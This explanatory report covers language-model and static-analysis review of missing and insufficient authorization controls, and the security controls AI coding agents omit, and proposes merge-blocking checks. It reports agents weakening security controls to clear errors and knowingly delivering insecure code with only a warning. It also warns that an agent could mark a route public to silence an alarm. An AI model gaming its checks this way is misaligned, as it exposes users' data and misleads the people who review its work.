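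SymCert has machine-checked proofs that its analyses are *sound* and *complete*. Soundness means that if an analysis reports that a property holds, no request violates it. Completeness means that every reported violation corresponds to a possible request. Completeness took extra work because a solver may return an impossible situation, such as a category that contains itself. SymCert repairs any such situation before it presents a counterexample.

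A team that has not written down any properties can compare two versions of a policy. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service where users may view their own photos and other people's public ones. A programmer splits the rule into simpler statements, one of which forbids access to private photos. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version allows less than the old one, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. After the programmer corrects the policy, the tool proves that the two versions are equivalent. But an equivalent policy keeps any mistakes the old one had.

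AWS's IAM Access Analyzer applies similar reasoning to the policies that control access to cloud resources. For example, it can report that people outside a company can read one of its storage buckets. The team still has to determine whether the company wanted to publish those files.

The proofs don't cover the solver, which Torlak treats as trusted. The engine that makes decisions in production is a separate program written in Rust, which Cedar's developers test against the verified model with large numbers of random inputs. AWS's promise that the results will exactly match production behaviour therefore depends partly on testing. Cedar's documentation adds the condition that the data must contain no references to missing records and no circular memberships.

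The application is the larger gap. A proof about the policy shows what Cedar will answer, but the delete route still has to call Cedar before every deletion and describe the invoice truthfully. This version does neither job properly:

```python
invoice = {"id": id, "owner": user.id}
if request.args.get("draft") != "1":
    if not cedar_allows(user, "delete", invoice):
        abort(404)
db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", [id])
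```

Even if the original policy is provably correct, this route will still delete anybody's invoice. It sets the owner to the caller, which is the access-token mistake, and it skips the `cedar_allows` check when the invoice is a draft. To find the incorrect owner, a reviewer has to trace where the value came from, as FLINT does. The skipped check is a missing control, which an ordinary search for paths that bypass `cedar_allows` will find.

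## How well language models do at each task

A team can also ask a language model whether a route is secure instead of using specialized tools. The model doesn't need a rule for each kind of control, and it can comment on a weak check as readily as on a missing one. Its accuracy depends partly on the flaw, but at least as much on how much code it can read and whether it has been given criteria for an adequate control.

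### Noticing that something is gone

Some evidence suggests that language models are bad at noticing absences. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub pull requests.

The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

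F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose ten lines are missing from a code change, and a model lists eight lines as missing, five of them correctly. Its precision is 5/8, its recall is 5/10, and its F1 is about 56 percent. A model that listed the whole original would have perfect recall but a poor F1, because most of the lines it listed would not be missing.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87 percent on poems and 95 percent on numbers, but only 31 percent on code changes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score on code changes, at 40 percent. On poems and numbers, models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for security review, where a single check may be missing from an otherwise complete program.

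When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleting lines, three of the models found nearly all the insertions in poems. They scored at least 86 percent on insertions in code changes, compared with between 29 and 36 percent on deletions. The comparison is a little unfair because a line about Harry Potter stands out in a code change, while a deletion often leaves code that looks normal.

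The researchers suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to draw on relevant parts of their input. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one. To test this, they put a marker wherever a line was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code changes rose from 36 to 65 percent, and the other two models also improved. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also reveal the number and location of the gaps.

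All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are better evidence of why absences can be hard to notice than of what current models can do. The task also differs from code review because the models were given the complete original, and an ordinary file-comparison program would have got every answer right. The reviewer of the invoice service has no second copy of the delete route with the ownership check in place, and has to know from the policy that the check belongs there.

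That makes review harder, but a reviewer only has to establish that no line does a particular job, not reproduce the missing line. The question "What is missing from this file?" resembles the benchmark's task, whereas "Which line checks that the user owns this invoice?" gives the model something specific to search for. Since the markers helped, the results suggest that the second question should work better, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

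FLINT, the access-control tool described earlier, uses a similar idea. Its model has to list every data access before the verifier looks for a check on each. This listing step can also fail. When Yang and colleagues replaced FLINT's usual model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a larger one from the same company, the larger model listed no data access for 22 of 141 endpoints, compared with 6 for the smaller one. Yang and colleagues had written the prompts while using the smaller model, which may explain some of the difference.

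### Real flaws with and without a check

Yang and colleagues had located the abused operation for 75 confirmed flaws. Of these, 43 had no check beyond authentication and 32 had a check that failed, so we can compare how often the same reviewer finds missing controls and insufficient ones.

The researchers gave these flaws to FLINT and to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which could read the whole repository. Both agents ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the results don't show how Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models would have done.

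| Reviewer | Found where there was no check | Found where the check failed | Gap in percentage points | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT | 27 of 43 (63%) | 18 of 32 (56%) | 7 | 0.6 |
| Claude Code | 22 of 43 (51%) | 12 of 32 (38%) | 14 | 1.2 |
| Codex CLI | 25 of 43 (58%) | 15 of 32 (47%) | 11 | 1.0 |

All three reviewers did better on missing checks. The last column shows how the gap compares with the variation to be expected by chance:

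z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/43 + 1/32))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the two kinds of flaw that the reviewer found, and *p* is the share of all 75 flaws that it found. For Claude Code, the formula gives 0.137 / 0.116 ≈ 1.2. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance, and all three values are well below that. A 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Code's gap runs from a 36-point advantage on missing checks to a 9-point advantage on insufficient ones. A study would need roughly 270 flaws of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points.

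The agreement between the three reviewers is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three used the same underlying model to examine the same flaws. If the 32 flawed checks happened to be unusually confusing, all three would have performed worse.

The flaws were also ones the researchers had found themselves. If they missed the most deceptive checks, the sample contains only the easier cases of insufficient controls and makes the gap look too small. The scoring could instead make the gap look too large, because an agent got credit only if it reported a location within five lines of the abused operation. An agent that correctly pointed to a faulty check in another function could have received no credit.

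Scores were much lower when a detection counted only if the tool pointed to the abused operation. On a related set of 41 vulnerable endpoints, Codex CLI reported something in 40 but pointed to the abused operation in only 23. Claude Code reported something in 34 and pointed to the operation in 21. A report on the right endpoint is therefore weak evidence that the tool has understood the flaw.

These figures measure recall, whereas the claim about missing controls is that the verdict is more reliable. A reviewer could find most of the missing checks and still raise many false alarms by reporting controls as missing when they exist elsewhere.

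Language models seem to have particular trouble with authorization that is spread over several files. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the security company Semgrep as showing that coding agents struggle with it. This could cause both kinds of mistake, since an agent that doesn't follow a call into another file may overlook a sound check there or fail to notice that the check is useless.

### Planted faults

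The agents did much better on insufficient checks that the researchers had created themselves. Yang and colleagues took endpoints that developers had repaired and changed each one so that the check remained but the original attack worked again. Every reviewer gave an answer on 31 of these, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which ran without an agent and saw only FLINT's code excerpts.

| Planted fault | Cases | Model with excerpts | FLINT | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
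|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The permission is too weak | 19 | 4 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| The check acts for the wrong user | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A failed check does not stop the operation | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 31 | 14 | 24 | 27 | 30 |

The agents flagged 27 and 30 of these 31 faults, though they had found fewer than half of the naturally occurring insufficient checks. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which here counted any finding inside the endpoint. The 31 faults were also simple changes to sound code, whereas a naturally faulty check may be part of a design that was confused from the start.

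The original vulnerable versions of the same 31 endpoints offer a fairer comparison because they were scored the same way. Codex CLI also flagged 30 of these, Claude Code 29, FLINT 27 and the model with excerpts 13. The reviewers therefore made at most three fewer detections when a plausible but broken check was left in place. The scores should have fallen further if insufficient controls were always much harder to recognise than missing ones, although some of the original versions probably contained faulty checks too.

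The kind of fault mattered more. The model with excerpts flagged 10 of the 12 checks that acted for the wrong user or didn't stop the operation, but only 4 of the 19 with a weak permission. Whether a permission is strong enough depends on the application's own rules, which the agents could look for in the rest of the repository. That is probably why they did so much better.

In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) collected 50 vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026, recent enough to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. They judged that an ideal static analyser could find 29 of them by a general pattern, while the other 21 depended on questions of meaning, such as what the application's authorization policy was or whether a check was adequate.

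Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned on identified 22 of the 29 (76 percent) and 12 of the 21 (57 percent). With CREED, the researchers' method, the same model identified 24 (83 percent) and 15 (71 percent). The gaps between the two groups are also within the range of chance (z of about 1.4 and 1.0). They don't measure the difference between missing and insufficient controls, because a missing ownership check also depends on policy and would normally belong among the 21.

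CREED prompts the model to infer what the developer must have believed when writing the code, then to judge whether that belief is reasonable. In one of the vulnerabilities, a content management system had a function that let users cancel a pending payment. The function checked that the payment belonged to the current site and was still pending, but not that it belonged to the user. The model inferred that the developer believed being on the same site was enough to justify cancelling the payment, and judged that belief unreasonable. The code makes much the same mistake as the permission-only version of the delete route.

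CREED still depends on rules that the model can infer. It missed a flaw in a file-sharing program that let users share files they weren't allowed to download. The application forbids this, but that rule can't be inferred from general security knowledge.

### Recognising a control that works

Reviewers also have to avoid flagging sound controls. To test this, Yang and colleagues paired the flawed and repaired versions of their 69 endpoints that had public fixes. A good reviewer flags the flawed version and accepts the repaired one.

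| Reviewer | Flawed versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 17% | 16% | 1% |
| Model with excerpts | 47% | 11% | 37% |
| FLINT | 85% | 27% | 63% |
| Codex CLI | 97% | 23% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 92% | 12% | 80% |

The percentages are averages over repositories, so that one project with many flaws doesn't dominate. The researchers ran CodeQL's access-control queries on every language except Go, but none of those queries concerned object-level authorization, so CodeQL's zeros don't show that static analysis can't find missing authorization. GitHub has written an object-level query for C#, but no program in the sample used C#.

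The static analyser Semgrep, running rules that look for unguarded routes, flagged repaired versions almost as often as flawed ones. The rules were evidently responding to something the repairs did not change, and may have been looking for the wrong control.

FLINT flagged more than twice as many repaired versions as Claude Code did. Yang and colleagues say this is mostly because FLINT keeps reporting an operation until it can verify the new check, while an agent can simply judge the check sufficient. The agents may also have flagged fewer repaired versions because the fixes were public and the model could have seen some of them in training.

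FLINT's verdicts on sound controls were also less stable. In a second run with fresh answers from the same model, FLINT again flagged 61 of the 69 flawed versions, but the number of repaired versions it flagged rose from 21 to 34.

Some reports of a flaw persist after developers have fixed it. In Liu and Böhme's study, CREED reported the known flaw in 39 of the 50 vulnerable functions, and in 6 of those it reported the same flaw in the repaired version. The researchers also checked the first finding in each of the 50 reports by hand, and 13 were false. In ten of these, the calling function or a guard that the function called already handled the danger. CREED analyzes only one function at a time, so, like a reviewer who reads `invoices.js` without opening `app.js`, it misses protections located elsewhere in the code.

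Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models had a stronger tendency to reject correct code. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct solution and one containing a bug, and asked whether the code met the requirement. Some prompts asked only for yes or no, others also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for both an explanation and a corrected version.

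On one set of 164 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave these results:

| Prompt | Correct solutions rejected | Buggy solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26% | 2% |
| With an explanation | 59% | 0% |
| With an explanation and a fix | 73% | 0% |

Asking GPT-4o for a fix seems to have encouraged it to find faults. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a milder form of the same tendency on these tasks, rejecting 26 percent of the correct solutions with the simplest prompt and 36 percent with the fullest. But Mistral's model rejected slightly fewer correct solutions when it also had to explain its answer, and accepted more of the buggy ones.

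Nearly half of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code were claims of a general logic error, often without an input on which the code would fail. Another 14 percent relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Two of the nine false alarms that Yang and colleagues identified in FLINT's top tier had the same cause.

When models correctly rejected buggy solutions under the fullest prompt, their explanations named the right type of bug for 81 percent of missing-logic bugs, a higher share than for the other types. For excess logic, more than half of the explanations named the wrong type. These results at first seem to support the idea that missing things are easier to recognise.

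But the 81 percent is the share of omissions that the models called omissions, not the share of "missing" verdicts that were right. A model that described every bug as missing logic would score 100 percent, no matter how often it was wrong about other bugs. The models did sometimes make this mistake. In one of Jin and Chen's examples, a loop stops at the wrong number, and a model described the bug as missing logic. Jin and Chen also used GPT-4o to compare the explanations with the correct labels, which adds some uncertainty.

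To reduce the false rejections, they ran tests on both the rejected solution and the model's proposed fix. They overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved alike, or if the fix broke working code. Averaged over the five models, this cut the share of correct solutions rejected on the 164 tasks from 55 to 16 percent, but slightly increased the share of buggy solutions accepted. The tasks were short exercises without security requirements, and most of the models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current security reviewers. The finding that results depend on the prompt is more useful.

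### Giving the model a criterion

The model in Deng and colleagues' study of Android apps made the opposite mistake and approved nearly any check when it had no criterion for what counted as sufficient. This happened in one stage of an experiment that gave the model increasing amounts of information about 500 code paths. In the first stage, the model received the task and the app's decompiled code. Later stages added the code relevant to each path, then categories of sensitive operations and data, and finally a criterion for a sufficient check.

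They did this with a DeepSeek model in their own tool, CALLIX, and with Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in any of these comparisons.

| Information given | CALLIX with DeepSeek: recall | Precision | Claude Code with Opus 5: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and code | 53% | 51% | 82% | 60% |
| Plus the relevant code for each path | 93% | 53% | 65% | 90% |
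| Plus categories of sensitive operations and data | 56% | 95% | 64% | 94% |
| Plus a criterion for sufficiency | 92% | 93% | 89% | 87% |

When given the relevant code but no categories, the DeepSeek model found 232 of the 250 vulnerable paths but also flagged 206 of the 250 safe ones. Adding the categories stopped most of these false alarms, but the model then missed 109 vulnerable paths. Adding the criterion largely corrected this.

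According to Deng and colleagues, many of the 109 missed paths had checks that an attacker could forge. This is the clearest evidence that a model can be much worse at detecting insufficient controls than at detecting missing ones.

Using a stronger model didn't make up for lacking the criterion. Without it, the agent with Opus 5 missed 89 vulnerable paths, only 20 fewer than the much cheaper DeepSeek model in CALLIX. With it, the agent missed 28 and raised 32 false alarms. The way the model applied the criterion evidently mattered too. Inside CALLIX, which applies the criterion in a separate step after working out what each check does, Opus 5 missed only 8 and raised 19 false alarms.

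The exact wording of CALLIX's instructions seems to have mattered very little. Deng and colleagues wrote 20 paraphrases that left the criterion and the evidence unchanged, and accuracy stayed between 92.2 and 92.8 percent. Processing all 500 paths cost US$1.29 with the DeepSeek model in CALLIX, about US$179 with Opus 5 in CALLIX and about US$447 with the Opus 5 agent.

GPT-4o rejected most correct solutions, while the DeepSeek model approved forgeable checks, plausibly because neither had a definition of "good enough". GPT-4o had to decide whether code met a requirement in ordinary language, and the request for a fix may have pushed it towards finding fault. The DeepSeek model had detailed categories for what was sensitive but no test of whether the protection was adequate, so it may have treated the presence of a check as sufficient.

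The same remedy would be harder to apply to the invoice service because someone would first have to supply the rule for who owns which invoices.

### How large the advantage is

Agents that can read the whole repository may be modestly better at detecting missing controls than at judging the controls that are present, perhaps by ten percentage points of recall, but the evidence is also consistent with no advantage. The advantage can be much larger when a model has to decide for itself what counts as adequate.

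In the studies by Yang, Deng, and Jin and their colleagues, half of the sampled code was flawed, so their results can be used to calculate what share of alarms and what share of approvals were right. A reviewer counts as approving any code in which it reports no flaw.

| Reviewer | Alarms right | Approvals right |
|---|---|---|
| CALLIX with DeepSeek, no criterion | 95% | 69% |
| CALLIX with DeepSeek, with criterion | 93% | 92% |
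| Claude Code with Opus 5, no criterion | 94% | 73% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5, with criterion | 87% | 89% |
| DeepSeek with excerpts from the code | 81% | 63% |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek, whole repository | 88% | 92% |
| Codex CLI with DeepSeek, whole repository | 81% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, with an explanation and a fix | 58% | 100% |

Alarms were 18 to 26 points more reliable than approvals when the Android reviewers had no criterion for sufficiency and when the DeepSeek model saw only excerpts. In the other rows, approvals were about as reliable as alarms or more reliable. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o with the fullest prompt accepted only 44 solutions, all of them correct, but more than 40 percent of its rejections were wrong.

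This doesn't quite test the claim, because the alarms cover missing and insufficient controls together, and GPT-4o's alarms concern ordinary bugs. But it does show that a language model's alarms don't always deserve more trust than its approvals.

The shares would also change in real code, where it is rare for half of the endpoints to be flawed. In an application with 1,000 endpoints, 100 of which have an authorization flaw, Claude Code with DeepSeek would flag 92 of the flawed endpoints and about 111 of the sound ones if it performed as it did on the 69 pairs. Only 45 percent of its alarms would be right. It would approve about 797 endpoints, of which 8 would be flawed, so 99 percent of its approvals would be right. In a program where most endpoints lacked a required control, the same reviewer's alarms would be right far more often than its approvals.

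## What AI coding agents leave out

For some controls, code from AI coding agents comes close to that last case. When a prompt asks only for features, the agents usually write a working login and simple ownership checks, but they rarely add rate limits and often leave out CSRF protection. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security tools.

### What company studies found

Tenzai, whose product is an automated hacking agent, had five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) each build the same three web applications from identical prompts that contained no security guidelines. Tenzai then searched for flaws with static analysers, its own product and Claude Code, and people verified each finding. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, while Tenzai's abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) gives 70.

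According to the abstract, CSRF protection, login rate limits and security headers were "nowhere to be found". Security headers are instructions a server sends to the browser to restrict what a page can do. Tenzai adds that in almost all cases the agents "didn't even try" to add such controls. There may have been a few failed attempts, but the abstract gives no count for each control.

The same agents produced no applications with exploitable SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert database commands, or cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. Tenzai attributes this to the standard protections that libraries and frameworks have against both of these older flaws. Authorization has no such ready-made solution, and the agents did worse as the rules became more complex, even though the prompts described them in detail.

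DryRun Security, which sells code review, had three agents build a family allergy tracker and a racing game through 30 pull requests. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that DryRun's scanner found 143 issues, and that 26 of the 30 pull requests had at least one. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

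Every codebase in DryRun's study defined rate-limiting middleware, but no agent connected it to the application. Searching the code for the limiter's name would have wrongly suggested that each application had rate limiting. In all the finished games, the agents also wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests but did not apply it to WebSocket connections, which stay open so that the game and the server can keep exchanging messages.

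Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* covers 27 small applications that Anthropic and OpenAI models built from scratch, and one large content management system that AI had rewritten to make it more secure. Xint, which sells automated security testing, used its own scanner. Resource exhaustion was the largest category, with 93 of 434 flaws (21 percent). It accounted for 71 of the 196 flaws in the new applications but only 22 of the 238 in the large one. The category also includes pages that return unlimited numbers of records and slow work that blocks the server, so not all 93 flaws are missing rate limits.

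Authorization flaws, by contrast, rose from 11 percent of the flaws in the small applications to 28 percent in the large one. Xint suggests that an ownership check is easy to write once but hard to repeat across hundreds of endpoints. This is plausible, but a single large application can't establish the effect of size, especially one that began as an older system. Xint calls its explanations hypotheses and had no human-written projects for comparison. It also contradicts itself, saying in one place that it proved all 434 flaws exploitable and in another that it ran no live exploits.

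Ong and Vikati did their study at Amplifying, which sells benchmarks of coding agents, not security tools. They ran 12 sessions, half with Claude Code on Opus 4.6 and half with Codex on GPT-5.4. In each session they gave the agent six prompts for features such as logins, file uploads and admin controls. The agents never added security headers, and 20 rapid failed logins did not trigger a delay or lockout in any session. But Codex passed every test of admin access control and Claude Code passed 94 percent, so these agents left out some kinds of controls more often than others.

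The twelve sessions also provide less evidence than they seem to, because each agent's three sessions in FastAPI, one of the two web frameworks, produced identical test results.

Four scanners, two for source code and two for outside packages, found nothing in any of the 12 codebases. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code* (Peng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar failure on a larger scale, in 3,700 short pieces of code written by five small open models. Where an authorization check was relevant, a language model acting as judge found it lacking in 536 of 848 cases, and four static analysers flagged none of them. Some of those cases may be false alarms, since a short piece of code often relies on its caller to check permissions.

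### Omissions in deployed applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examines a random sample of 200 public web applications that were already online and had been written almost entirely by AI agents, mainly Claude Code and Lovable. In vibe coding, a person describes an application in ordinary language and an agent writes the code. Fan works at Microsoft, which sells the coding agent GitHub Copilot. Language models searched the code for flaws, another agent tried to confirm them, and two of the researchers reviewed those that remained. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and only 18 applications had none.

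Broken access control affected 64 percent of the applications. That category includes both incomplete and missing checks, so the figure doesn't show how often a check was missing. Logging failures affected 28.5 percent, which is probably an underestimate because the researchers kept only flaws they considered exploitable, and missing logs are rarely exploitable.

### Why agents leave controls out

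The usual explanation is that agents build what the prompt asks for, and few people ask for a rate limit on logins. An application without one still works in a demonstration. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) traces these omissions to the way models generate code, which favours code that runs and satisfies the literal request.

Deng, Fan and Meng's data support this explanation for 658 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities. After examining the code and commit history behind each one, they attributed these 658 to "hidden security rules", meaning requirements that the user never stated. Many of these omissions had no visible effect on how the application worked. In an experiment with eight models, *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) found vulnerabilities in 66 percent of cases when the requirements were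 ambiguous and 52 percent when security openly conflicted with a feature. The conflict may have made the models more likely to take security into account, but the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

Of the remaining flaws, 110 arose because an agent added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it. One application required a key for a new group of routes but left 11 older handlers open. Another 50 arose because an agent put off a task and never returned to it. One login route contained a note to add password verification later and logged in anybody who supplied a registered email address. A further 100 appeared when an agent weakened a control to get rid of an error. In these cases, the project often contained some sign that a control was necessary.

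*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents write more secure code when neighbouring code already contains the relevant defence, even when they are not told to imitate it. They also copy insecure patterns, so a control missing from the first route may be missing from later ones too.

Results from applications built from scratch don't apply directly to older projects. In the established applications that Yang and colleagues examined, only 40 of the 112 new flaws involved a check that was missing entirely.

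### Whether asking for controls helps

If agents leave out controls because nobody asks for them, asking should help. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, tested this with Claude Code running Opus 4.8. The agent built six applications twice, once from a plain specification and once from the same specification with a section of security requirements. The plain versions had 51 confirmed flaws, 13 of high or critical severity. The versions built with security requirements had 24, none of high or critical severity.

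The added section asked for CSRF protection, and the agent supplied CSRF tokens. It also told the agent to follow the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web security risks, throughout the application, but it did not mention security headers, and both versions lacked them. Naming a control therefore seems to work better than asking for good practice in general. However, the agent built each version only once, and Andročec alone judged the flaws.

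*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes a larger experiment with 400 applications, in which a paragraph of OWASP-based requirements cut reported findings by about a third with two agents. The requirements also roughly doubled both the number of outside packages that the applications declared and the number of known vulnerabilities in those packages. The researchers had not checked which of the reported findings were real.

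A general request for secure code can also help. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) added one sentence to each of 450 tasks, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not show the same gain. Most solutions were still insecure. The reminder helped least with flaws where the model had to decide which data to withhold or which addresses the server should refuse to contact.

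Deng, Fan and Meng compared several ways of prompting a coding agent. For 70 of the vulnerabilities in their set, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and gave an agent the same task again. They ran each of eight configurations three times per vulnerability, for a total of 1,680 runs. The table shows how often the flaw reappeared in seven of the configurations.

| Configuration | All 70 flaws | Flaws from unstated requirements |
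|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Prompt also asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Agent also has security-hardening instructions | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Prompt also asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% | 36.4% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% | 24.2% |

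Asking for production-ready code, without naming any security controls, cut the flaws from unstated requirements by three quarters. The detailed technical prompt produced worse results, and the researchers think it led the agent to follow the specification too literally. The stronger model did no better overall than the standard one.

The researchers chose tasks that had gone wrong once, and the original agent might also have got many of them right on a second attempt, so the 25.7 percent doesn't mean that a newer model would avoid three quarters of such flaws.

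In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a recommendation instead of a fix.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Broken by Default* (2026), which used older models such as GPT-4o, an instruction to write secure code lowered the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8 to 60.8 percent. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tested 12 agents on 186 real programming tasks and found that hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested written security requirements on 28 solutions. With the requirements, 86 percent of the working solutions resisted every attack, compared with 65 percent without them. But the number of solutions that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18.

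What gets left out also depends on the tool. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh et al., 2026) compared authentication code from several agents under four kinds of prompt. Google Antigravity's code lacked CSRF protection under all four, and Cursor's lacked it under two. One of the two GitHub Copilot configurations included it every time, and the other never did.

### How the base rate changes an alarm

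The *base rate* here is the share of applications that lack a control. It affects how far to trust an alarm, even if the reviewer stays the same. Suppose a reviewer has 90 percent *sensitivity* (another name for recall) and 90 percent *specificity*, meaning that it correctly clears 90 percent of the applications that have the control. For 1,000 applications, the results are:

| | 80% lack the control | 10% lack the control |
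|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 720 | 90 |
| False alarms | 20 | 90 |
| **Alarms that are right** | **97%** | **50%** |
| Correctly cleared | 180 | 810 |
| Wrongly cleared | 80 | 10 |
| **Clearances that are right** | **69%** | **99%** |

In general, if the base rate is *b*, the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *c*, the probability that an alarm is right is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)).

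With these figures, an alarm multiplies the odds that the control is missing by *s*/(1 − *c*) = 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1 if 80 percent of applications lack the control, and from 1:9 to 1:1 if 10 percent lack it.

"Missing" is the more reliable verdict by 28 percentage points at the higher base rate, but the less reliable one by 49 points at the lower base rate. Absence checks on agent-written code may therefore have a good reputation partly because agents so often leave controls out. The effect should be strongest for rate limits, which agents rarely add, and weaker for admin checks, which they usually include.

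Better prompts change the base rate of missing controls too. If a team starts asking for CSRF protection and the share of its applications without it falls from 80 to 10 percent, the code is safer, but half of the reviewer's alarms are now false.

The base rate is uncertain because the sample is small. If agents added rate limits in 22 percent of sessions, a run of 12 independent sessions without one would still occur about 5 percent of the time, so Ong and Vikati's result is compatible with rate limits being missing in 78 percent of sessions. This hardly matters for the reviewer in the table, because about 97 percent of its alarms would still be right.

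If every application in a test set lacks a control, the test can't measure how often a detector raises false alarms. If none of Tenzai's 15 applications had CSRF protection, a program that printed "CSRF protection missing" without opening a file would have been right about all of them. The program has perfect sensitivity and no specificity, but testing its specificity requires applications that have the protection. If only 10 percent of applications lacked it, nine out of ten of the program's alarms would be false.

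To measure specificity, researchers have to test the reviewer on code that has the control. Pairs like Andročec's would help, because a reviewer that reports missing CSRF protection in both versions is evidently not responding to the tokens. The test should also include applications with a less obvious defence, such as a check of the browser's Fetch Metadata headers. Otherwise, a reviewer that recognises only tokens would get a perfect score.

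The number of protected applications also matters. A reviewer that clears 30 out of 30 could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 10 percent, because a reviewer with that rate would clear all 30 about one time in twenty.

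## Designing automated review of agent-written code

An automated review can act more readily on a finding that a control is missing than on a finding that a control is adequate, provided someone has written down which controls each route needs. For the invoice service, this suggests a four-step procedure. The team lists the required controls, and a fixed rule blocks a merge if one is missing. Analysis and tests then try to establish that the existing controls work, and a person decides the cases they leave unresolved.

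### Listing what each route needs

*SPLASH* (2026), a study of insecure generated code, notes that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a static rule to match. A tool therefore needs rules, set in advance, for where checks belong. It can't infer these rules from patterns in the code, because a coding agent may have left the same control out of every route.

A written standard avoids that problem. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a long list of requirements that a reviewer can check one at a time. Version 5.0 came out in 2025. The standard covers web applications in general, so somebody still has to work out how it applies to each route. An agent can draft that interpretation if a person corrects it.

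OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends that, during design, teams list the types of user, the resources and the operations, and decide which combinations to allow. It also advises settling these requirements before looking at frameworks, so that a framework's features don't determine them.

For the invoice service, the list could look like this:

| Route | Required controls |
|---|---|
| `POST /login` | Rate limit, log of failed attempts |
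| `GET /invoices/{id}` | Login, ownership, log of refusals |
| `POST /invoices/{id}/pay` | Login, ownership, CSRF protection, log of payments and refusals |
| `DELETE /invoices/{id}` | Login, ownership, CSRF protection, log of deletions and refusals |

That makes 13 obligations. The list belongs in a file that the coding agent can read but only a person can change, because otherwise the agent could silence an alarm by marking a route as public. Most web frameworks can print the routes they serve, so a script can compare the two lists and reject any route that nobody has classified. This check would catch a forgotten administration page before anybody read its code.

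### Blocking a merge when a control is missing

Suppose the agent's first commit has a working login and checks ownership before showing or paying an invoice, but its delete route checks only the user's permissions. The commit has no rate limit, CSRF tokens, or logging.

| Control | Routes that need it | Routes that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 3 | 0 |
| Ownership | 3 | 1 |
| CSRF protection | 2 | 1 |
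| Rate limit | 1 | 1 |
| Logging | 4 | 4 |

Seven of the 13 obligations have no control. The delete route counts as having CSRF protection because browsers normally block `DELETE` requests from other sites.

The team can simplify the rules by requiring a standard form for each control. For example, an ownership rule could require every statement that touches an invoice to follow a call to `owns(user, id)` or contain the condition `owner_id = ?`. This rule would raise many false alarms on an old application where programmers have written the check in a dozen ways. False alarms are less of a problem in new code, because the agent can quickly rewrite a valid check into the standard form.

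All seven findings should block the merge, because omissions missed early can remain in the code. In the DryRun study that Help Net Security describes, Claude Code's first pull request for the racing game contained a destructive endpoint without authentication, and the endpoint was still open at the end of the project. DryRun recommends scanning every pull request and the whole codebase, because each kind of scan catches different flaws.

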